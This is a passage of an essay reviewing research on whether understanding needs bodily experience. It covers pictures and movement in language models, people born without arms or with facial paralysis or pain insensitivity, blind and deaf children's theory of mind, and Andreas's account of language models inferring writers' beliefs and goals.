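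A more direct way to measure the effect of pictures is to take a text-trained model, train it further on pictures, and compare the two versions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, collected such pairs. Their first test used 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed this example if its internal state for "small" was closer to the one for "little" than to the one for "big", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

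Adding pictures changed the score by less than one percentage point in four of the five pairs given this test, and lowered it by eight points in the fifth. BERT, an early text-trained model, scored highest, at 72 per cent.

The test doesn't measure only sensory knowledge. Some models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", which suggests they relied on spelling. CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions, did seem to benefit from pictures, and had the best score on visual words, at 75 per cent. What a model gains from pictures may depend on how its training uses them.

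Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions meant to require imagining an experience. Across four pairs of models, the version with pictures scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average. People scored 86 per cent, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent.

Nearly all of that gap came from the visual questions, the hardest of which were about space, such as whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than the hips when the hands are behind the back. On questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, people scored 88 per cent, the text-trained Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 86, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92. By 2024, text was already enough to answer everyday questions about these four senses about as well as people do. The models mainly lacked the ability to mentally rotate a shape or a body, and training on still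 pictures with captions did little to provide it.

### Colour metaphors

People also use colour to describe things that have none, such as moods and meetings. In *Statistical or embodied* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared how colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT do this. Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* reports that the study included more than 500 colour-seeing men and more than 150 colour-blind men, and used the text-trained GPT-3.5. Each participant chose which of a dozen colours best fitted a word, such as an emotion, a school subject or an invented word. The researchers put each question to the model more than 100 times.

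For each word, between 20 and 40 per cent of people chose the same colour, compared with about 8 per cent if they had picked at random. Colour-seeing and colour-blind people made very similar choices. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but often chose a different colour from people. Like people, it linked "math" with blue, but it overwhelmingly chose green for the invented word "gricker", for which people most often chose grey.

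GPT-3.5 had more trouble when it had to use its associations in a new way. Asked to choose a colour for the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink, while the model most often chose purple. Guilbeault thinks people succeed because they understand what an opposite colour is, but pink isn't opposite blue on a colour wheel. People may have been thinking of the custom of blue for boys and pink for girls, which anyone could learn from text, so the model's failure needn't come from never having seen a colour.

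The groups also interpreted metaphors. A model can learn the settled meaning of familiar ones like "on red alert" from how people use them, so unfamiliar ones are a better test. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that ChatGPT explained "a very pink party" sensibly, through pink's associations with happiness, love and kindness. It did worse with "the meeting made him burgundy", which a person can work out by picturing a face growing darker than red.

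Painters were more likely than any other group to use their experience of colour to understand unfamiliar metaphors. ChatGPT explained its answers through such experience less often than people did. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that associations in language may account for much of how colour metaphors are understood, and that hands-on experience adds to what those associations provide.

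The comparisons between groups of people are weaker evidence than they may seem. Most colour-blind people see many colours, so their agreement with everyone else doesn't show that people can understand colour metaphors without seeing colour. Painters work with pigments, but they also read and talk about colour more than most people, and the study doesn't show which of these helped them. GPT-3.5's odd colour choices may be specific to that model, since GPT-4's associations matched people's well in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. However, GPT-4 was also trained on images, which could explain the match.

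### Movement and robots

In Xu and colleagues' study, text-trained models did worst on movement. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, instead trained a system to act and tested whether its internal states came to resemble those of a language model. Their agent moved around a simulated two-dimensional grid and learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" by imitating a program that could already do so. Its representations of all the words were the same at the start of training, so any later differences came from learning to act.

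Milano and Nolfi then compared the agent with three text-trained models on 108 instructions. On average, the agent and a language model shared about 70 per cent of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, compared with 13 per cent for random representations. The researchers conclude that language and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

The match may show little more than that the agent and the language models both separated picking things up from avoiding them. The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, such as "pick up" and "avoid", with three kinds of object and six colours, so each instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others. If two models grouped the instructions by opening phrase and arranged them at random within each group, they would share 15/17, or 88 per cent, of their 15 nearest neighbours, but only 1/17, or 6 per cent, of their single nearest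 neighbours. The observed figures were about 70 and 5 per cent. Text clearly conveys the difference between picking up and avoiding, but a grid world in which "pick up" is a single command can't test whether text conveys how to grip a key.

Language models have since begun to control robots. According to the AI company Anthropic, newer models are much better at turning images and other sensory information into suitable actions, but they still cannot control a humanoid robot without a separate controller that has already learned how to move. These models use more than text, so their success doesn't show what text alone teaches about movement. It does show that, with help from a movement controller, a system can learn to direct a body without having grown up in one.

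How well a model operates a robot depends heavily on what it has to control. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive the robot's joints directly, but can navigate and handle objects when they supervise a trained controller. The model then chooses where to go and what to pick up, while the controller keeps the robot upright.

People write a great deal about what to do and when, but very little about how to control their bodies while doing it. Recipes explain when to lift the pan but not how hard to grip the handle, and few people could describe how they balance on one leg. This gap in writing may explain why models know little about movement, but the gap would also exist if such knowledge could come only from practice. Models also take time to think between commands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on using language models to operate robots, treats this delay as a current limitation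 that engineers can probably overcome.

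## Understanding actions, expressions and pain one has never had

Text-trained models did worst on movement, which left open whether anyone can fully understand a movement without having made it. If people born without arms recognise what others do with their hands, then this level of understanding doesn't require having made the movements oneself.

An influential theory predicts that people will have trouble understanding actions they have never performed. In 1992, researchers recording from single cells in monkeys' brains first described what were later called mirror neurons. *Is there a link between motor learning and mirror neuron system* explains that these cells become active both when a monkey grasps a piece of food and when it watches someone else do so. The neurophysiologist Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that people, too, understand what someone is doing by covertly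 doing it themselves, a process called motor simulation.

In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) divide the proposed process into two steps. First, seeing a movement activates the commands the observer would use to make it. Then the observer recognises the action because she knows what she is doing when she carries out those commands herself. Rizzolatti and colleagues accepted that people could also recognise actions by sight alone, but held that only this process gave an immediate understanding that went beyond how an action looks.

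Someone born without arms can't take either step. She has never carried out the commands, and brain studies suggest that her motor cortex doesn't represent the missing limbs, because neighbouring body parts have taken over the space. She should therefore be slower or less accurate than other people at recognising hand actions, but not kicks. By the same reasoning, someone whose face has never moved should have trouble reading other people's expressions.

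### People born without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this prediction in eight experiments with five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. Like other people, they also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless an arm could reach that position only awkwardly. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of motor simulation, but these participants had never moved a typical arm.

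The results were less clear for films that showed the actor only as dots of light marking the main joints. Compared with other people, three of the five participants recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, but the other two did slightly better on arms. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from those two that vision alone could be enough even with so little visual information. But when they reanalysed the scores, they found that about 30 per cent of typical people would show a larger advantage for arms. Motor experience might still help a little, but five people were too few to tell.

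The 2023 study therefore added three people, making eight, and compared them with 27 controls of similar age. In the first test, an actress mimed 20 arm actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants watched 14 increasingly long versions of each film, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and named the action after each one. Their score was the number of the first version from which they were always right, so a lower score was better.

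The second test used 12 dots to show 20 arm actions and 20 other actions, such as walking backwards. The researchers had chosen the actions by showing them to other people with and without the dots for the elbows and wrists. Removing those dots reduced recognition of the arm actions from 88 to 8 per cent, but hardly affected the others (94 to 92 per cent). For the third test, an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions on ordinary film.

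| Test | Score | Born without arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimed arm actions, in films of increasing length | Median version needed, of 14 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions shown as dots | Median correct, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions shown as dots | Median correct, of 20 | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions, mimed on film | Mean correct, of 20 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

On clear films, people born without arms and controls both needed a little less than a second. The data were six times more likely if people born without arms were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse. With dots, people born without arms scored much lower on arm actions than on other actions, while the controls' scores differed less. The data were 6.8 times more likely if the groups really differed in this way than if they did not.

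The dot scores in the table leave out one participant who was also born without legs. She did worse than the controls on both arm and leg actions, as the theory would predict, but a single person may find dots difficult for other reasons. When the researchers compared all eight people with the controls on arm actions alone, the evidence for a difference was weak (a ratio of only 1.6). Comparing each person's scores on arm actions with their scores on other actions gives better evidence.

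Both groups recognised nearly all the actions in the third test, so the arm actions shown as dots were not simply unfamiliar. But a test this easy can't reveal small differences, so the first test is better evidence that people without arms recognise clearly visible actions normally.

The group was also more varied than "born without arms" suggests. Three of the eight had no arms at all, but one had fully working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, so she could presumably simulate some finger movements. The group's trouble with the dots may also have another explanation. People with arms have watched their own arms move since infancy, so they may recognise the dots better because they have seen more of such movements, rather than because they have made them.

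### When simulation might help

Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that simulation can help in difficult conditions but isn't needed in ordinary ones. Normally, the visual system breaks an action down into postures and movements, which the brain compares with stored descriptions of known actions. A good match lets the observer recall what she knows about the action, including its usual purpose. This can then activate her own way of doing the same thing. When people born without arms watch a hand at work, the brain areas they use to move their mouths and feet become active. That activity can't be a copy of the hand's movement, and on this account it results from recognising the action.

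If no stored description fits, simulation could help in two ways. It could keep a movement in mind for longer, much as silently repeating a telephone number does. People born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. Simulation could also let the observer identify an action from the commands for making it. Some people who can no longer recognise letters by sight after brain damage can read by tracing them, because they know which letter their hand is making.

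People rarely need to recognise dots in daily life, but Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect simulation also to help with actions that are unfamiliar or partly hidden. In support, they cite experiments in which interfering with the motor system harmed recognition most in people who already found the task hard. Seeing the room where an ambiguous action takes place also makes it easier to recognise, so simulation isn't the only possible help.

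Patients who lose control of their movements later in life have not had a lifetime to develop another way of recognising actions. One of them, J.R., had a disease that progressively damaged the brain areas for controlling action, yet over three years J.R. continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as other people. Such patients are evidence against a possible defence of the original theory, which is that most people rely on simulation and people born without arms have developed unusually good vision for actions to compensate.

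### Reading faces without being able to imitate them

Moebius syndrome is a very rare condition, present from birth, that paralyses most or all of the face. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, compared 11 people who had it with 25 highly educated young adults. They chose five difficult tests, including some that supporters of the motor simulation theory had cited as requiring simulation. In two of them, participants identified expressions shown for 150 milliseconds or for a second. In the other three, they identified faint expressions on film, judged states of mind such as scepticism or suspicion from the eyes alone, and distinguished genuine smiles from forced ones.

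Two of the 11 performed normally on all five tests. They also tended to confuse the same expressions as the controls did, which suggests that they weren't using an unusual method. One of the two had among the most severe paralysis in the group. When they tried to imitate expressions, both made much the same slight movements whatever the emotion, and people watching films of them couldn't tell which emotion they were attempting. These two cases are enough to refute the claim that reading faces efficiently always requires simulation.

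Each of the other nine fell short on at least one test, but facial paralysis is probably not the main reason. Moebius syndrome often affects eye movements and vision as well as the face. Four of the nine scored far below normal on a test of perceiving shapes and patterns, while the two who passed everything had ordinary scores. Seven of the nine did as badly or worse at identifying faces or at recognising emotion in a voice, and neither task should depend on imitating an expression. Only one person did reliably worse on an expression test (the smile test) than on all of these comparison tasks.

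The standard for passing was also strict. A participant had to score no more than .85 standard deviations below the control average on each of the five tests, and about one in five typical people would fail any single test. If the tests were unrelated, .8⁵, or 33 per cent, of typical people would pass all five. The true share is probably higher, because people who do well on one such test are likely to do well on others. Still, many people whose faces move normally would fail at least one, so two passes out of 11 is less striking than it first seems.

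Supporters of the theory also point out that people do worse at some of these tasks when researchers disrupt their motor cortex with magnetic pulses or have them wear a mouth guard. Vannuscorps and colleagues reply that the motor and visual areas of the brain are connected, so disrupting one may affect the other. The motor system could also influence performance without being necessary for it, just as watching a speaker's lips changes what people hear, though they can still follow a conversation on the telephone.

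### Judging pain without having felt it

According to a similar theory, people understand others' pain by partly reproducing it in themselves. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested this theory with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain and so grow up feeling little or no pain from injuries.

When these participants read or heard about imaginary painful situations, they rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely to infer pain from a facial expression. But when they watched films of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their ratings were lower and more varied than other people's, and the films upset them less.

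People who had never felt pain did as well as everyone else at judging injuries described in words, so they knew which things hurt. They had more trouble applying that knowledge to silent films of injuries that nobody described or reacted to. A verbal description names what has happened, and people often hear that burns or broken bones are very painful, whereas someone watching a silent film has to judge for herself how bad an injury is. A text-trained model always receives a situation in words, but a robot that has to judge an accident through a camera is in a position more like that of the film viewer.

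Among the participants who could not feel pain, those with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, whether they judged it from faces or from injuries. The controls showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues suggest that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. The correlation fits that explanation but can't show that empathy caused the higher ratings.

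A later brain-imaging study by Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron suggests what these people may rely on instead. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* that 13 people with the condition and 13 controls watched films of injuries and pained faces. The insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers had associated with feeling pain, became active in both groups. In people who have never felt pain, this activity can't be a replay of their own pain. The researchers think it may reflect how distressing the sight is, since grief and social exclusion also activate these areas.

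More activity in these areas went with more physical arousal in the controls, but not in the people who couldn't feel pain. In that group alone, people with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. They may have been working out what the injured person was going through, perhaps by drawing on their own experience of emotional pain.

### What these learners still had

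All these people lacked one kind of bodily experience but had many others. People born without arms may hold a cup with their feet, and people with facial paralysis feel happiness and sadness and can express them in their voices. People who can't feel pain know fear and grief. They can also be injured, so their empathy doesn't test the argument that only a vulnerable being can care about others.

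Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, argue that studies of people born without limbs rule out motor simulation as a strict requirement for understanding actions, but not simulation of every kind. The people in these studies could see, and someone who has watched people play the guitar could imagine how it looks without imagining doing it. Even in people with arms, thinking about actions consistently involves brain areas in and around those that respond to visual motion, but not the motor areas. Ostarek and Bottini consider colour a stronger test, because people can experience it through only one sense. None of the people in these studies had to learn about actions from language alone, as a text-trained model must.

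Recognising an action is also easier than knowing why someone is doing it. A woman may pick up a cup with the same movement whether she wants to drink from it or wash it. *Effects of intention understanding and brief imitative experience* cites an experiment in which the mirror system responded more strongly to a hand clearing away empty plates than to one picking up a teacup to drink. It takes this as evidence that the system helps people understand intentions. But the clue to the intention was the state of the table, which someone without arms can see just as well. Even with that clue, if the woman believes an empty cup still has tea in it, an observer may misjudge what she will do next.

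## How blind and deaf children come to understand other minds

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to predict behaviour from them, theory of mind. They usually test it with a false belief, because if the belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting the facts without considering what anyone believes. For example, to predict that someone will try to drink from a cup, an observer who knows the cup is empty has to set aside what she knows and go by what the other person believes.

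*Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* (Pijnacker, Vervloed and Steenbergen, 2012) describes the best-known version, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. Another doll, Ann, then moves the marble to a box. Young children who are asked where Sally will look when she returns often say the box, where the marble is. They begin to give the right answer, the basket, between the ages of three and five. This is a first-order task because it concerns someone's belief about the world. A second-order task concerns a belief about another person's belief. For example, if Sally secretly watched Ann move the marble, children would be asked where Ann thinks Sally will look. Children usually master such questions between five and eight.

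Another first-order task uses a container with something unexpected inside, such as pencils in a sweet tube. The child says what she expects to find, looks inside, and then says what a friend who hasn't looked would expect. This is unfair to blind children if the misleading clue is a printed label, so researchers have used familiar songs with the wrong ending and egg cartons full of bouncy balls. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used an opaque thermos cup that held sunflower seeds. Blind children handle such cups every day, so the seeds are as unexpected to them as to sighted children.

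### A delay that closes

Yang and colleagues gave two first-order and two second-order tasks to Chinese children from schools for the visually impaired and from ordinary schools. Totally blind children could perceive light at most. Legally blind children could see more, but their acuity was below 0.3, where 1 is normal. The researchers counted any sight loss by age three as congenital, so some children may have seen for a time. They excluded children whose blindness came from brain injury or premature birth.

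Sighted children reached full marks on both kinds of task by age 8, and both groups of visually impaired children did by 11, so the study mainly compared children aged 7 to 10. The last row of the table adds the study's sighted 6-year-olds, whose vocabularies were about as large as those of the older visually impaired children.

| Group | Number | Vocabulary score | First-order (of 4) | Second-order (of 4) |
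|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, 7–10 | 60 | 51 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, 7–10 | 33 | 34 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind, 7–10 | 23 | 34 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
| Sighted, 6 | 18 | 32 | 4.00 | 2.61 |

Yang and colleagues report that the gap between totally blind and sighted children depended on verbal ability. Blind children with small vocabularies scored far below sighted children, while those with large vocabularies did about as well. But nearly every sighted child got full marks, so the gap would narrow with vocabulary if blind children with larger vocabularies simply scored better. Also, hardly any sighted child of that age had a vocabulary this analysis would count as small.

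The rows of the table allow fairer comparisons. The totally blind and legally blind children were the same age and had equally large vocabularies, but the totally blind children did reliably worse on first-order tasks, so even a little sight seems to help. On second-order tasks, the totally blind children scored only slightly below the sighted six-year-olds, which suggests that smaller vocabularies explain much of that gap. Some of these figures come from very few children. For example, only four of the totally blind children were seven years old, and none of them passed a second-order task.

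In a second study, Yang and colleagues asked 166 visually impaired people aged 7 to 19 about social blunders. For example, a woman might forget that a friend gave her a vase and tell that friend it's ugly. To understand the blunder, a listener has to realise both that the speaker didn't mean to offend and that the friend will be hurt. Greater age and a larger vocabulary each independently predicted higher scores. Residual vision did not predict scores once the researchers took both into account, but average acuity was only 0.02, so they were mostly comparing no sight with very little. A good vocabulary also makes it easier to follow a story and explain an answer, whether or not it helps someone understand people.

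### Why some studies found no delay

Pijnacker and colleagues compared 24 visually impaired Dutch children with 24 sighted children of similar age and verbal intelligence. The visually impaired group did at least as well on first- and second-order stories, and understood lies, jokes and irony equally well. But only three of the visually impaired children were totally blind, by Yang and colleagues' count, and the group's average age was about ten, when any delay would be nearly over.

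The comparison also left out the task with misleading containers. Every sighted child got full marks on it, so that group had no variation to analyse, but five of the visually impaired children lost marks. If the groups were equally able, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in 20.

The cause of blindness matters too, because many conditions that damage sight also affect the brain. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* (Molinaro, Micheletti and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that link some blind children's social difficulties to brain damage rather than to lack of sight. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) cites a study by Begeer and colleagues in which only children whose blindness had a neural cause were late to develop theory of mind. Brain damage can't easily explain the delay Yang and colleagues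 found, since they excluded children with brain injuries.

In *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023) tested 12 children whose blindness came from the eye or optic nerve and 21 sighted children, all aged 4 to 11. The children listened to 20 short stories and answered questions about what the characters believed, wanted, intended and felt. Blind children got 70 per cent right and sighted children 80 per cent. This difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers added sighted children outside this age range. The groups did not differ significantly on false-belief questions alone, or on questions about what a character had seen. But with only 12 blind children, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

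In a larger study, which Richardson and colleagues summarise, Brambring and Asbrock gave 45 blind children false-belief tasks based on touch and hearing. The children reliably passed at 6.7 years, compared with 5.1 for sighted children. The best estimate is therefore that blind children come to understand first-order false beliefs a year or two late. Studies that put the age as high as 12 often used tasks with visual components or included children with other disabilities.

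Sight could help in several ways. Children who can see learn from their own experience that looking leads to knowing. They can also watch how people react. Someone who frowns on opening a cupboard, for example, probably expected to find something else there. And before they can talk, sighted children share attention with adults by following the adults' gaze. Molinaro and colleagues report that at about two and a half to three years old, fewer than a third of children with profound visual impairment shared an interest in a toy or event with an adult, compared with over 80 per cent of sighted children. Parents and blind infants can share attention through touch and voice instead, but this often develops later.

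Sighted children don't seem to need sighted parents to learn to understand what other people believe. In *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026) found that sighted children with blind parents did no better or worse on belief tasks than those with sighted parents.

### Blind adults

By adulthood, the brains of blind and sighted people seem to respond to other people's beliefs in much the same way. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned people while they took in passages about what someone believed. The passages activated the same network in adults blind from birth as in sighted adults, including the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. These areas responded more to beliefs than to bodily sensations. The response was also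 similar when the character had formed the belief by seeing something. Rebecca Saxe told MIT News that this organisation might be innate or depend on experience such as language. Richardson and colleagues found the same general pattern of activity in blind children, but it was weaker than in sighted children.

Sak-Wernicka tested how well blind adults understand the people around them, which a brain scan can't show. The study used 12 short dialogues based on overheard conversations and filmed with actors. Nineteen people who had been blind since birth or early childhood listened to the soundtrack, while 20 sighted people watched the film. Nobody talked with the participants, despite the study's title. Everyone then chose what a speaker intended, believed or felt. In one dialogue, a man wants to hear a CD that a woman has bought. After a pause, she says "Pull the tab!", and the question is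 what she thinks he is having trouble with. The answer is opening the CD, which a viewer could presumably see but a listener had to work out.

Blind participants answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly and sighted participants 62 per cent. The gap was no wider on questions about beliefs concerning other beliefs. Sak-Wernicka concludes that the blind participants could reason about other minds but had less information to reason from. That is plausible, but comparing them with sighted people who heard only the soundtrack would have tested it directly. The groups also differed in education, since the sighted participants were university students and staff and four of the blind participants had only a primary education.

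### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Unlike blind children, most deaf children can watch faces and follow people's gaze, but at least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born. Many of these children have little access to any language until they start school. In the first study of how deaf children understand false beliefs, 65 per cent of 8- to 13-year-olds did poorly, according to *Emotion recognition and false belief in deaf or hard-of-hearing preschool children*.

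Those children may have misunderstood the questions. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, therefore used pictures that needed very little language. In one, a boy is fishing and reeds hide the end of his line. The child being tested lifts a flap, sees that the boy has hooked a boot, and then chooses one of four pictures to put in the boy's thought bubble. The correct choice is a fish.

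The researchers compared 19 native signers, who had grown up with a fluent signer at home, with 32 late signers from hearing families. The native signers averaged 1.42 out of 2 at just under six years old. The late signers averaged 0.34, although they were nearly a year older. Hearing four-year-olds scored 1.30 and three-year-olds 0.35, so the late signers performed like hearing children about half their age.

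Woolfe and colleagues then selected 12 children from each group with similar scores on a test of sign-language grammar. The gap widened, with native signers averaging 1.58 and late signers 0.17. All 24 children chose correctly when the boy had caught a fish, so they understood how the task worked. Differences in spatial ability, planning and control of attention did not explain the gap either. The researchers suggest that the late signers had missed years of conversation about what people think.

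Another theory gives grammar a larger role. "The boy thinks that he has caught a fish" can be true even if the clause inside it is false, so learning such sentences might give a child a way to represent a false belief. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's understanding of these clauses and their vocabulary both predicted their success on false-belief tasks, even tasks with almost no words. Woolfe and colleagues' results don't rule this theory out, because their grammar test covered features such as plurals, negation and position, but not clauses about what someone thinks.

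Early signing may not remove every difference between deaf and hearing people. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing young adults on tests of second-order beliefs, double bluffs and sarcasm, and a few native signers did no better than the other deaf participants. The review questions this result because the groups also differed on the control questions, and because the test was probably given in writing.

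### Signers in Nicaragua

Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a centre for special education in Managua brought deaf children together. The first group created an early form of the language, and later groups learned it from them and developed it further. The first group therefore grew up with other signers, but their language was still taking shape.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. Scientific American describes the test as a series of pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants chose between two final pictures, one showing the returning boy looking under the bed and the other showing him looking in the new place. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental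 states, such as "know" and "think", and did not show that they understood false belief. People whose language developed during the study also improved on the test.

This is better evidence than a comparison between groups, because the same people changed as their language did. Years of experience with other people had not been enough on their own, and neither, apparently, had a shared language with few signs for thinking. About ten years later, Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, retested five members of the first group and found no further improvement.

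The age at which people start to sign also matters. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, gave a picture task like Woolfe's to 22 deaf signers on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. Of the 11 who had started to sign by age ten, ten passed. Of the 11 who had started later, four passed, although they were 24 years old on average and had been signing for about six years. How long people had signed did not predict success.

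Gagne and Coppola also tested four deaf adults who had never learned a shared language. These "homesigners" communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented, and had ordinary social lives. They correctly judged what another person could see and how an object looked from where that person sat. In the false-belief tasks, they first fell for a trick themselves, such as a matchbox that held a key, and then predicted what a newcomer would do. The researchers paid them for correct predictions, but all four failed. Rather than guessing, they predicted that the newcomer would pair the matchbox with a lock instead of a candle or cigarettes, as if the newcomer already knew about the key.

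The comparison groups make this result less clear. Eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling had known a full language from birth, but only three passed the matchbox task. Four of them, and none of the homesigners, passed an easier task with fake biscuits. If both groups had been equally likely to pass, all four passes would have fallen among the Spanish speakers about one time in seven. Schooling, or familiarity with being tested, may therefore explain part of the homesigners' failure. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports the same contrast between seeing from another person's viewpoint and understanding that person's mistaken belief.

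All these tasks require a deliberate choice. The Transmitter points out that some toddlers look towards the place where a mistaken person will search before they can give the right answer, and that nobody had tested the Nicaraguan signers for this. Answering questions about beliefs correctly doesn't guarantee this quicker kind of understanding. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) found in *False belief understanding in deaf children* that children with cochlear implants did better than chance when answering a question about a story they had heard, but not on two wordless tasks, one of which recorded only where they looked.

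### Conversation, beliefs and wants

Blind children with good access to language are a little late to understand that people can hold false beliefs, while some deaf people with good sight but little early language still do not understand this as adults. Language seems to matter more than sight for this ability. But simply ranking the two would be misleading, because the blind children had more than language to learn from. They could also hear tones of voice, had wants and mistaken beliefs of their own, and had people to talk to.

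Taking part in conversation gives a child evidence about other minds. If she asks for "the cup" and her father brings the wrong one, she learns that he had a different cup in mind. When she says the biscuits are in the tin, her brother may tell her that she only thinks so because she was out of the room when they were moved. A text-trained model is trained only on such exchanges between other people. The studies of deaf people can't show how much this difference matters, because the late signers had missed both other people's conversations and the chance to take part in them.

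The evidence about wants and intentions is more limited, and some of it suggests that people need less language to understand them. Morgan and Kegl also had their participants retell a silent cartoon in which a man finds a rich woman's money and argues with himself about keeping it. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states in their retellings. Early learners mentioned an average of 6.55 of these and late learners 5.64, which was not a reliable difference. The eight people who had failed the false-belief task often described desires, decisions and goals, but only three mentioned that the woman didn't know she had dropped the money, and only two mentioned a later deception.

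Late learners found wants easier to understand than false beliefs, perhaps because a want is often visible in what someone reaches for, whereas a false belief may not show until it leads to a mistake. But the cartoon showed the man being tempted, and someone can describe such a familiar scene without being able to predict what a person with unusual wants will do. The late learners had also been signing for at least two years, so their results can't show what people without any language understand about wants.

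Blind children's results on desires are harder to interpret. Richardson and colleagues used stories to ask children about desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Blind children did slightly worse than sighted children overall, but not reliably worse on false beliefs. Their extra mistakes may have been about what the characters wanted or felt, which sighted children can often read from a face, but the researchers did not report separate scores for those questions.

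## How well text-trained models judge beliefs and intentions

A child learns about other minds partly by taking part in conversations, whereas a text-trained model learns from text that other people wrote. That text doesn't directly record what the writers believed or wanted, but Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can learn about beliefs and goals because they help predict what a writer will write next.

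Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe that root vegetables have feelings, so common knowledge about rutabagas is little help in continuing the sentence. To continue it well, a model has to work out what else such a person is likely to believe. Andreas describes writing as a process with three steps. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances, whose probabilities are

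p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D),

where the sum covers every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to U. A model isn't forced to represent these hidden causes, but its predictions should improve if it does.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small neural network was trained to predict 10,000 ten-item articles without any information about who wrote them. By the fifth item, the type of author could be predicted from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy.

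This is close to the highest accuracy possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw the first five items from a single set in 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, of articles. Those articles are indistinguishable from the work of an author who believes only that set. Getting only these wrong gives an accuracy of 1 − (1/3 × 1/16), or 97.9 per cent. The internal state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started it in the average state for authors of the first type, 89 per cent of what it produced was consistent with that type.

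Andreas also found signs of this in models trained on real text. One model, trained only to predict Amazon reviews, had a single unit that indicated whether a review was favourable with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that unit's value made the model write praise or complaints. In another experiment, researchers edited the internal states of text-trained models to represent a beaker in a laboratory procedure as empty, and the models then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Goals also affected what models wrote. When a prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the share of truthful answers to questions about common myths rose from about 38 to 58 per cent.

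These results cover narrow parts of what people believe and want, as Andreas acknowledges. A favourable review is a very simple intention. Even so, 42 per cent of Professor Smith's answers were wrong. All the experiments used English.

Text is also probably more informative about motives than about textures, because people often explain why they did things, and a motive affects what they write even when they never mention it. For example, a complaint about a hotel and a thank-you letter to it will differ in nearly every sentence, while the feel of the towels might affect only one sentence.

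But people leave out obvious motives just as they leave out typical colours. They also give reasons that make them look good, so a model might learn how people justify themselves better than it learns why they act.

### The first tests and the changes that broke them

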